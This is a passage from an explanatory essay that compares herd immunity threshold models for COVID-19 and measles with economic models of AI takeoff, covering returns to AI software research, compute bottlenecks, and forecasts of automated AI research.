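Infections continue after the population passes the threshold. Dividing the second equation by the first shows that S + I − ln(S)/R0 stays constant throughout an epidemic. With an R0 of 2.5, this means that 23 per cent of the population is infected when infections peak. Every three of those people go on to infect about two others on average, who infect fewer still, so many more people catch the disease before the epidemic dies out. The share that is never infected, S∞, satisfies S∞ = e^(−R0(1 − S∞)), which gives 11 per cent. The other 89 per cent catch the disease, compared with a threshold of 60 per cent.

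The difference of 29 points is the overshoot. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, proved that the overshoot in this model is at most 29.8 per cent of the population, which occurs when R0 is about 2.15. The first strain of COVID-19 was close to that worst case. With an R0 of 15, the overshoot is only 7 points, because almost everyone has caught the disease before the peak.

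A government that aims for herd immunity through infection therefore has to plan for the final number of infections, unless it can slow the epidemic so that few people are infected when the population crosses the threshold, which is difficult to time. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, simulated restrictions that began in mid-March and ended on 30 June. Under moderate restrictions, less than half the population was infected and there was no second wave. Severe restrictions left so many people susceptible that a second wave followed, and more people were infected in total than under moderate restrictions.

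### What changes when people differ

Britton and colleagues also dropped the assumption that people are all alike. They divided the population into six age groups, with contact rates from a survey, and then into three levels of social activity. Half of each age group had normal activity, a quarter had half as many contacts, and a quarter twice as many. With an R0 of 2.5, age differences alone lowered the threshold from 60 to 56 per cent, activity differences alone to 46, and the two together to 43.

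The threshold falls because a virus infects the most sociable people early, and their immunity slows its spread the most. When the model population reached herd immunity, 72 per cent of very active people aged 20 to 39 had caught the disease, but only 15 per cent of the least active people over 60. Random vaccination does not target the most sociable people, so its threshold stays at 60 per cent. Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and called the resulting threshold of 43 per cent an illustration, not a best estimate.

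Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, found exact formulas for the same effect. They give every person a fixed trait and measure its spread by the coefficient of variation ν, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If people differ in susceptibility, meaning how easily they catch the disease, the threshold is

1 − R0^(−1/(1 + ν²))

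If they differ in the number of contacts, which affects both catching the disease and passing it on, the threshold is

1 − R0^(−1/(1 + 2ν²))

Both formulas assume the trait follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with many low values and a tail of high ones. Both reduce to 1 − 1/R0 when ν is zero. The table gives the results for R0 = 3.

| Coefficient of variation (ν) | Threshold if susceptibility varies (%) | Threshold if contacts vary (%) |
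|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 52 |
| 1 | 42 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |

The third row shows why. When 42 per cent of the population has caught the disease, 58 per cent is still susceptible, which is far too many to reach the threshold in the basic model. But these people are on average only 58 per cent as susceptible as the original population, and 0.58 × 0.58 is about one third, which is 1/R0.

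The two papers give nearly the same threshold when they use the same amount of variation. Britton and colleagues' activity levels have a coefficient of variation of 0.48. With that value and an R0 of 2.5, the formula for contacts gives a threshold of 46.4 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent in their simulation. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it suggests that the choice of equations mattered little here. The dispute over COVID-19 was about the value of ν, which nobody had measured well.

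Very uneven contacts also lower how infectious a disease must be to spread, which is a different threshold from the share of people who must be immune. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani studied epidemics on networks where a few people, the hubs, have an enormous number of contacts. They found that in an infinitely large network of this kind the infectiousness threshold approaches zero, so even a barely infectious disease can persist. Real networks are finite, so the threshold is low but not zero.

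In the version of Montalbán and colleagues' model with varying contacts, R0 is (1 + ν²)β/γ. Suppose β/γ is 1.5. If everyone has the same number of contacts, R0 is 1.5 and vaccinating a third of the population at random prevents an epidemic. If ν is 3, R0 is 15, and random vaccination has to reach 93 per cent. But the population would reach the herd immunity threshold through natural infection after only 13 per cent had caught the disease. Großmann, Backenköhler and Wolf (2021), in *Heterogeneity matters*, found a similar pattern in simulated networks, where hubs raised the reproduction number early in the epidemic but lowered the herd immunity threshold.

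### Why early case counts could not settle the matter

In 2020 Gabriela Gomes, Ricardo Aguas and colleagues fitted models of this kind to the first wave in Belgium, England, Portugal and Spain, and estimated thresholds of roughly 10 to 20 per cent. The table shows that this requires a ν of about 2 to 3 for susceptibility, or 1.5 to 2 for contacts. *Trajectory of COVID-19 epidemic in Europe* (Colombo, Mellor and colleagues, 2020), which Gomes co-authored, estimated an average threshold of 15 per cent by assuming that the disease killed 0.3 per cent of those infected. It attributed most of the slowdown in deaths to immunity rather than restrictions.

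A case curve shows how fast an epidemic grows or shrinks, but not why. Suppose R0 is 3, 10 per cent of a population has caught the disease, and each case now infects 0.9 others. One explanation is that everyone is equally susceptible and restrictions have cut transmission by two thirds, since 3 × 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.9. Another is that restrictions have cut transmission by half and susceptibility varies with a ν of 2, since 3 × 0.5 × 0.9⁵ is also about 0.9. The threshold is 67 per cent under the first explanation and 20 per cent under the second. Both explanations fit the data equally well until people return to their old behaviour.

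*Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves* shows the same problem with three scenarios that all fit the reported infections up to July but then diverge.

Modellers therefore had to assume how quickly the effect of restrictions had faded. Fox, Potu and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 herd immunity threshold is not low*, reran the code that Aguas and colleagues had shared. It assumed that measures took 21 days to reach full strength, held for 30 days and disappeared over the next 120. Infections stayed low through the summer, when restrictions were assumed to be fading, so the model could match the data only if immunity was keeping infections down. Fox and colleagues instead used the slower fading suggested by an Oxford index of government policies, which lasted between 828 and 1,130 days. The estimated threshold tripled for England, rose sixfold for Belgium and Spain,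 and rose tenfold for Portugal.

Aguas and colleagues had tested this assumption at 150 and 180 days, seen little change, and concluded that the result was stable. Their range was far too narrow, because the estimates ran from about 5 to 85 per cent across the wider range that Fox and colleagues tried.

The revised figures are also estimates, because the index records what governments ordered, not what people did, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge. Their stronger result is that case counts alone cannot determine the threshold. This result mattered because the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020 had called for lifting restrictions on young and healthy people, and Fox and colleagues thought its claim that immunity was already controlling the spread relied on the low estimates. They projected almost 650,000 deaths in the four countries if governments let the virus spread, about five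 times as many as the low thresholds implied.

*Detecting and quantifying heterogeneity in susceptibility using contact tracing data* proposes another way to measure the input, by comparing people who do and do not catch a disease after known contact with a case. Such data were scarce when governments had to decide.

### What happened next

Evidence against the lowest threshold estimates came within months, as infections rose again across Europe in the autumn of 2020. In Stockholm, about 11 per cent of people had caught the virus by the end of the first wave and about 22 per cent by February 2021, according to antibody surveys cited by Carlsson and colleagues. Immunity was not the only reason infections stopped at those levels, since Swedes had also changed their behaviour, but a threshold near 10 per cent is hard to reconcile with a second wave that doubled the total.

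Carlsson and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same numbers. A well-regarded Swedish model had predicted that about 30 per cent of people in the Stockholm region would have been infected after the first wave, even with large cuts in contacts. They think standard models tend to overestimate the size of epidemics, partly because susceptibility varies. They argue that a population with varying susceptibility behaves almost as if a fraction θ were completely immune from the start, which gives a threshold of (1 − θ)(1 − 1/R0). They also say this variation is almost impossible to measure, so θ has to be estimated from the course of the epidemic, where it is again hard to separate from the effects of behaviour.

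Manaus, a city of more than two million people in the Brazilian Amazon, came closer to an unchecked epidemic. In *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*, Buss, Prete and colleagues (2020) tested blood donors every month. The share with antibodies peaked at 52.5 per cent in June and fell to 25.8 per cent in October. The number of people ever infected cannot fall, so antibodies were fading below the level the test could detect. After correcting for this, Buss and colleagues estimated that 76 per cent of the population had caught the virus by October.

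The correction is itself a model that changes the estimate a great deal, and researchers still disagree about the result. Kadelka, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Antibody Waning in Cumulative Incidence Estimation From Sequential Serosurveys*, used antibody measurements from patients with known infections and estimated 47.6 per cent from the same survey. A separate study that followed people in Manaus found 42 to 45 per cent. Prete, Buss and colleagues (2022), in *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology*, instead used repeat blood donors and estimated 75 per cent by December. They argue that patients with symptoms are a poor guide to how fast antibodies fade in ordinary donors, whose infections were mostly mild.

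Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 10 to 20 per cent. In the models of Montalbán and colleagues, an unchecked epidemic with an R0 of 3 and a threshold of 20 per cent infects about a third of the population, overshoot included. Manaus exceeded that despite some restrictions. This shows that the estimates for Belgium and Portugal don't hold everywhere, though they could still be right for those countries, where contact patterns differ.

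The basic model also fits the Manaus data only in part. Nguyen and colleagues took an R0 of 2.3 for the city and found that the predicted overshoot of about 29 per cent matched the 30 per cent in the data from Buss and colleagues. But the model predicts that 57 per cent of the population has been infected by the peak and 86 per cent by the end, while the data that Nguyen and colleagues used give 36 and 66 per cent. Both predictions are about 20 points too high, so the errors cancel when the first is subtracted from the second to get the overshoot.

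A large second wave hit Manaus in December 2020 and January 2021. Faria, Mellan and colleagues (2021), in *Genomics and epidemiology of the P.1 SARS-CoV-2 lineage in Manaus, Brazil*, traced it to a new variant, whose share of sequenced samples rose from zero to 87 per cent in about seven weeks. They estimated that the variant was 1.7 to 2.4 times as transmissible as earlier strains and evaded 21 to 46 per cent of the protection from earlier infection. Their model suggests that fading immunity alone could not explain the wave.

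The middle estimates are that the new variant was twice as transmissible and that earlier infection gave 68 per cent protection against it. If the original R0 was 2.5, each case of the variant would still infect about 2.4 others if 76 per cent of the city had already been infected, and 3.4 if 48 per cent had. The second wave is therefore weak evidence of whether Manaus had passed the threshold for the first strain. *COVID‐19 in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a review, reports that Iquitos in Peru also had a second wave, although surveys there had found antibodies in 70 per cent of people.

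### Immunity and behaviour that do not last

The basic model also assumes that immunity is permanent, which proved false for COVID-19. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 with waning immunity in the UK population* describes how, when immunity fades, the infection persists indefinitely if R0 is above 1. If R0 is 2.5 and immunity lasts a year on average, the immune share settles near 60 per cent, but only because about 60 per cent of the population catches the disease every year. The formula 1 − 1/R0 still gives the threshold, but reaching it no longer makes the infection die out.

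Partial immunity also has a threshold. In a model by Montalbán and colleagues, recovered people can catch the disease again at a fraction σ of their original risk. If σ is below 1/R0, the disease dies out and some people are never infected, but if σ is above 1/R0, everyone eventually catches it repeatedly. With an R0 of 3, past infection has to cut the risk by more than two thirds for the disease to die out.

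The other assumption is that a person's trait never changes. Tkachenko, Maslov, Elbanna and colleagues (2020), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, let social activity vary over time. The people who are busiest in the spring catch the virus first, so the epidemic slows well before the real threshold. By the autumn other people are busy, and the virus can spread again. Tkachenko and colleagues call the pause "transient collective immunity" and warn that an infection peak is not a sign of herd immunity. This effect could lead a model with fixed traits, fitted to a single wave, to overestimate the variation and so underestimate the threshold.

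In 2022, Gomes and her co-authors published a revised analysis in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, using data on deaths in England and Scotland through much of 2021. They still argued that models without individual variation exaggerate epidemics and the effect of restrictions. Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2022), the journal version of the formulas, repeats the point in its introduction. The low threshold estimates that Gomes and her co-authors gave for COVID-19 were wrong, but the direction of the effect of variation is well established, and even Fox and colleagues credit them with demonstrating it.

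### Measles

The simple formula has been most useful for measles. Infection protects people for life, two doses of vaccine protect about 97 per cent of those who get them, and the virus has not evolved to escape the vaccine in six decades of use. Epidemiologists can also compare many years of records from before and after vaccination began.

Textbooks put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18, but a 2017 review in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* by Fiona Guerra and colleagues found that published estimates vary much more widely. Some of that error matters little for the policy because the threshold changes so little when R0 is high. A similar relative error in the R0 of COVID-19 would have changed the threshold by many percentage points.

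The usual target for measles vaccination is two doses for 95 per cent of children. Britton and colleagues calculate the required coverage by dividing the immunity threshold by the vaccine's effectiveness. If the vaccine is 97 per cent effective, 95 per cent coverage makes 92 per cent of people immune, which is enough for an R0 of up to about 12.7. An R0 of 15 would require 96 per cent coverage. The 95 per cent policy target is therefore close to the model threshold but not equal to it.

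Variation between people works against vaccination policy. Unlike infection, vaccination doesn't tend to reach the most sociable people first, and parents who refuse it often live near each other. A national average can therefore obscure places where coverage is far below the threshold. In Gaines County, Texas, the centre of a measles outbreak of 762 cases that began in January 2025, about 82 per cent of children starting school were vaccinated. If those children mixed only with each other, the formula would give a reproduction number between 2.5 and 3.7.

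The United States recorded more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over three decades, when about 92.5 per cent of children starting school were vaccinated. In January 2026, an outbreak in South Carolina grew larger than the earlier one in Texas. The model would lead us to expect such outbreaks below the threshold, but it can't predict when a case will arrive from abroad or which community it will reach.

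Health authorities count measles as eliminated in a country when no chain of transmission has lasted 12 months. Canada lost that status in November 2025, after the same strain had circulated for more than a year, and the Americas lost their regional status at the same time. The United Kingdom, where about 84 per cent of five-year-olds have had both doses, lost it in January 2026. The status of the United States came under review in 2026 over whether the outbreaks in Texas, Utah, Arizona and South Carolina belonged to one continuous chain.

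## How compute-based models produce an AI takeoff

In models of AI takeoff, AI progress speeds up by itself if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. This threshold is much like a reproduction number of one in epidemic models. Epidemiologists can count cases, but no company yet exists in which AI does all the research, so AI modellers have to infer the effect of doubling research effort from what human researchers achieved in the past.

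### The 2023 framework

Much of this work builds on a framework that Tom Davidson published in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to all of them. He called the 20 per cent starting point fairly arbitrary. AI is "able to automate" tasks if companies could profitably switch to it within a year and would have enough chips to do so, whether or not they go ahead. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* therefore separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, which regulation could delay for decades.

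The framework measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a better algorithm lets a company train the same system with half the computation, effective compute doubles. For the largest training run, effective compute is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess was that a system able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20 per cent of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He had little evidence for these figures. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size would take AI from 20 per cent of tasks to all of them, which implies a factor of roughly 100,000. A comparison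 of brain size with IQ, which he called a heroic extrapolation, gave a factor of about 100.

Takeoff time is then roughly the gap in effective compute divided by its yearly growth, both measured in orders of magnitude. Davidson estimated that rising investment alone would increase effective compute about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years to cross, and a 100-fold gap takes about four.

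The feedback loop shortens this time. As AI automates more tasks, it speeds up software and hardware research and raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs, which produce AI that can automate still more tasks. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles. With unlimited AI labour on the automated half, it rises eightfold in Davidson's central settings, and no further, because the human half holds it back. At 75 per cent automation the same two limits are 4 and 64. In his simulations automation cut the takeoff from about 12 years to about 5. (The 12 replaces the earlier 8 because the full simulation includes more delays.)

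Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, down from five, and 80 per cent of the runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median fell partly because he rejected draws which implied that the AI of 2023 could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy, and this reduced the typical gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. It also fell because he allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

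His sensitivity analysis ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed. The computation needed to train a system that can do everything ranked first and the size of the gap second, and these two inputs also had the weakest evidence. The penalty for putting more researchers to work in parallel ranked third and the returns to software research fourth. When he lowered the median training requirement by a factor of 100,000, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

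Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Davidson's measure is different, but AI research seems to be near the point where his takeoff period begins. Attention has moved to what happens once AI can do all of the research, when the returns to software research determine the result.

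### The runaway condition

Most of the models describe software progress with one equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × L^λ

S is the efficiency of AI software and L is research effort. The parameter β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. The parameter λ measures how much the pace of improvement rises when more researchers work at the same time, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.

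Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to S. With suitable units, S can replace L, and the growth rate of software becomes

(dS/dt)/S = S^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The model's threshold is therefore r = 1, where the returns parameter r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above 1, each doubling of cumulative effort produces enough new AI labour to make the next doubling faster.

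Under the same equation, each doubling of software takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one. The table applies this to ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, when the first takes 100 days.

| r | λ | Tenth doubling (days) | All ten doublings (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 476 | 2,461 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 160 | 1,278 |
| 1.0 | any | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 73 | 860 |
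| 1.2 | 1 | 35 | 628 |

With r = 1.2 and λ = 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the equation gives infinitely good software after 917 days. This is impossible, so a modeller who wants to follow the process for long has to add a limit.

Crossing this threshold has a more gradual effect than crossing the fold in the climate equations. With λ at 1, ten doublings take 1,032 days if r is 0.99 and 970 days if it is 1.01. A government could hardly tell the two cases apart for years. Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether progress eventually accelerates without limit or slows down, but the speed over the next few years depends just as much on λ and the starting pace.

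Chan and colleagues' estimates illustrate this, though their paper doesn't point it out. They average estimates from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. If software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and most economists assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.3, the central value in the Forethought model described below, the tenfold speed-up takes about six years with the same r and starting pace. By then software would have become a trillion times as efficient, which may not be possible.

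### What the evidence says about r

When research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the ratio of the two rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), the most recent estimate, compares several published values. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied other areas of AI in 2025.

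| Estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1.

Estimates of r differ partly because the growth rates behind them are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets r at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. It also lists estimates of software progress from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to 10-fold, for all improvements together. With research inputs still tripling, those two figures would give an r of 0.37 and 2.1. The growth rate of research inputs is no more certain. Ho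 and Whitfill counted authors on published papers, Tadepalli used staff numbers at AI companies, and Cunningham and colleagues wanted to include computing power but could not find out how companies divide their budgets.

Chan and colleagues list errors that push estimates of r in both directions. Historical estimates come from years when computing power grew quickly, and some software improvements only work at large scale, so r would probably be lower with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and including them would raise r.

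They also point out that existing estimates measure the cost of training a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the cost of running it. Tadepalli tried to correct this by using the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Those data alone give an r of about 1.36, but they cover few systems and a short period, so Tadepalli pooled that estimate with three based on training, which lowered the result to 1.07.

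Tadepalli also changed the equations. In the usual model, enough weak researchers equal one excellent researcher, so some number of first-year students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's version, AI has to improve both in efficiency, by doing its existing tasks with fewer resources, and in capability, by learning to do a growing share of tasks. Progress runs away only if both improve fast enough. Capability did so in 85 per cent of 200,000 simulated draws, efficiency in 56 per cent, and both in 49 per cent.

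Tadepalli says that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure would be about the same if the evidence were much better or much worse, because the central estimate of r for efficiency is close to the threshold of 1 and about half of the draws fall on each side however wide the range is. The breakdown of the uncertainty is more useful. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a run explodes, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none explode, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth.

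These values of r all assume that AI labour grows in step with software. Cunningham and colleagues propose a condition that analysts can check today, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from more efficient software. If the product is above 1, progress sustains its own acceleration. They set the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. With these values, the condition is met only if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

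Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 index points between a model from February 2025 and one from 2026, that is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point. The researchers think the survey overstates the gain, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it appears to be getting stronger.

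The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research, which is contested. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate the paper lists, the return is 2.1 and the required gain drops to about 7 per cent. The survey figure exceeds that, which reverses the conclusion.

Even a product above 1 may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until little room for improvement remains. If code wastes half of a chip's capacity, for example, fixing it can at most double the chip's useful output. AI could also speed up its own research long before it became much better at anything else.

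### Years of progress within one year

The best-known attempt to turn r into a forecast of speed is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation, and Davidson wrote the paper with Thomas Houlden. They start from the day that an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Chips stay fixed from then on and only software improves. Four inputs drive the result, and all are drawn from ranges:

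| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns parameter r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement (years of recent progress) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour (λ in the table above) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The returns parameter falls steadily as software approaches its limit, which prevents the infinities.

Forethought estimated about a 60 per cent chance that three or more years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that ten or more would. It attributes half of recent progress to software and half to extra computing power, so achieving three years of total progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software progress.

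Forethought's middle value of r, 1.2, comes from a series of adjustments to an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision data. Forethought doubled the estimate because more efficient training also makes systems more capable, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. It lowered the estimate to 3 because the number of chips for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because some past gains came from working at ever larger scales. Finally, it subtracted 0.5 because good ideas will be scarcer by the time AI does the research. The factor of 2 used in the doubling is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With a factor of 1.7, the final value of r would be 1.0, and with 2.5 it would be 1.5.

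The range then runs from a third of the middle value to three times that value, and r is distributed uniformly on a logarithmic scale within it. This gives a 58 per cent chance that r exceeds 1, which Forethought reports as roughly 60 per cent. If the middle value were 0.83, as in the chess estimate, the same method would give 42 per cent.

The forecast of three years of progress in one depends more on the initial speed-up. If r were exactly 1, software progress would jump when the AI researchers arrived and then keep a constant pace. Three years of progress in one would require six years of software progress, and so an initial speed-up of at least six. The probability of drawing a speed-up that large from Forethought's range is 60 per cent, close to the full model's 57 per cent for the forecast. Ten years in one would need a speed-up of 20, which has a probability of 17 per cent, compared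 with 18 per cent in the full model. The match is partly luck, because the feedback lifts some runs above these thresholds while diminishing returns and the limit on software keep others below them. The feedback does matter over shorter periods. Forethought puts the chance of three years of progress within four months at about 40 per cent, compared with 21 per cent at a constant pace.

So the headline result doesn't require a runaway. It depends largely on the guess that AI researchers would at first speed up software progress 2 to 32 times, and that guess is based mostly on opinion. Five human researchers who answered a survey expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times faster. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, their answers were nearly three times as high. Forethought chose a middle value below most of its estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would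 already have made the easy improvements.

Davidson and Houlden write that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted" and that at most one significant figure deserves attention. They say they relied on guesswork throughout, most of all in estimating how much room for improvement remains. They still conclude, roughly, that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a new paradigm. They got similar results from two variants of the model, one in which each new system takes time to train and one in which automation arrives gradually.

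The worry about such work is that its presentation hides the guesswork. Smooth probability curves and an online calculator look the same whether the inputs come from measurements or from five people's opinions, and people are more likely to repeat a figure of 60 per cent than the caveats beside it. Cunningham and colleagues also object to the equations that other economists have written for how human researchers, AI and computing power combine to produce better software. They think nobody understands this process well enough to choose an equation, and would rather measure the effect directly. Still, writing the model out lets readers discover how much the initial speed-up matters, which would be much harder with a verbal argument.

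### The compute bottleneck

The strongest objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a company with a million brilliant AI researchers might still have to wait for results.

Economists express this with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power for experiments and L is cognitive labour, each set to 1 today. The two weights of one half give computing power and labour equal importance at the start. The parameter ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is 0, progress depends on the square root of K × L, and more labour always helps. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ).

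| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

A small change in ρ greatly changes the ceiling but has little effect when labour is only ten times as abundant. We can therefore learn little about the right-hand columns from data on ordinary industry, where the ratio of workers to machines varies perhaps twofold.

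Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the objection and several replies. The research institute Epoch AI had cited a study of American manufacturing that estimated ρ at about −0.4, which would limit software progress to about six times its present speed. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times the present speed.

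Some of the replies are objections to the evidence. Estimates over longer periods find a ρ closer to 0, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. AI systems that think fast could reorganise quickly. The economic data also cover increases in the number of workers, while an explosion would involve smarter and faster ones. Forethought also argues that a ceiling below ten is implausible in itself, given how much unlimited talent could do with smaller and better-designed experiments. This last reply is an intuition about the answer, so it carries little weight with anyone who does not share it.

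Another reply is that AI research can advance by several routes, some of which need few chips, and only one of them has to work. From these arguments, Forethought concluded that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

Forethought also says that a ρ of −0.2 would hardly matter in the early stages. That seems too optimistic given its own numbers. In the earlier paper's central case, a 1 per cent rise in cognitive labour raises research output by half a per cent, and r is 2.4 times that response, or 1.2. With a ρ of 0, the response stays at one half. With a ρ of −0.2, it shrinks as labour becomes abundant, so r drops to 1 once labour has grown about fivefold, and to about 0.5 after a thousandfold increase. In Forethought's scenario, the arrival of AI researchers multiplies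 cognitive labour by 900 on the first day, which would push r well below 1. Progress would jump and then start to slow, so society would still have to cope with the jump but not with runaway growth.

The most important reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. Both inputs then grow with software, so r in the central case becomes 2.4 and stays there until software nears its limits. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better software does not increase their number. Forethought responds that this number has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, and progress did not slow. But research staff grew quickly in the same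 years, which may have hidden a tightening bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Chips and labour were substitutes in their baseline model, but complements when they accounted for the growing size of the largest systems. The sign of ρ therefore depends on which kind of experiment matters, and data from four companies over eleven years are not enough to determine that. Chan and colleagues still described the evidence as mixed in September 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues called it inconclusive.

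### GATE and the choice of structure

Epoch AI's own model, *GATE* (2025), is an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics for models that join a physical process to the economy. It combines AI development driven by computing power, the gradual automation of tasks, and economic growth. It differs from Davidson's framework mainly in how it treats investment. Davidson assumed that spending on AI jumps to a faster path once the world "wakes up", which he set at the point where AI could automate about 6 per cent of tasks, and he called his treatment of investment hacky. GATE calculates investment within the model and makes rapid changes to it costly. Epoch AI offers GATE as a sandbox for exploring scenarios, where users can change the parameters and add policies, so its results depend on what they enter.

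GATE's central value for how easily one task can replace another corresponds to a ρ of about −0.64. If that value also described chips and labour in the equal-weight formula above, it would limit software progress to three times its present pace, ruling out a runaway. Tadepalli uses the same value as a baseline, but in that model AI keeps learning new tasks, so the human bottleneck recedes. Uncertainty about substitution then explains only 2 per cent of whether a run explodes. The model can produce this result because it leaves out computing power for experiments, as the paper acknowledges.

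Better data could narrow the choice. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the chips, and with both.

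## Forecasts of automated AI research and their record

Most of the takeoff models start on the day that AI can do all AI research, so they need a separate forecast of that date. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published such forecasts since April 2025, along with its code and its reasons for each revision. Outsiders can therefore see how the forecast dates change when people find errors in a model and when new measurements arrive.

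### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is best known for its month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario roughly matched Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that this median had moved later by publication.

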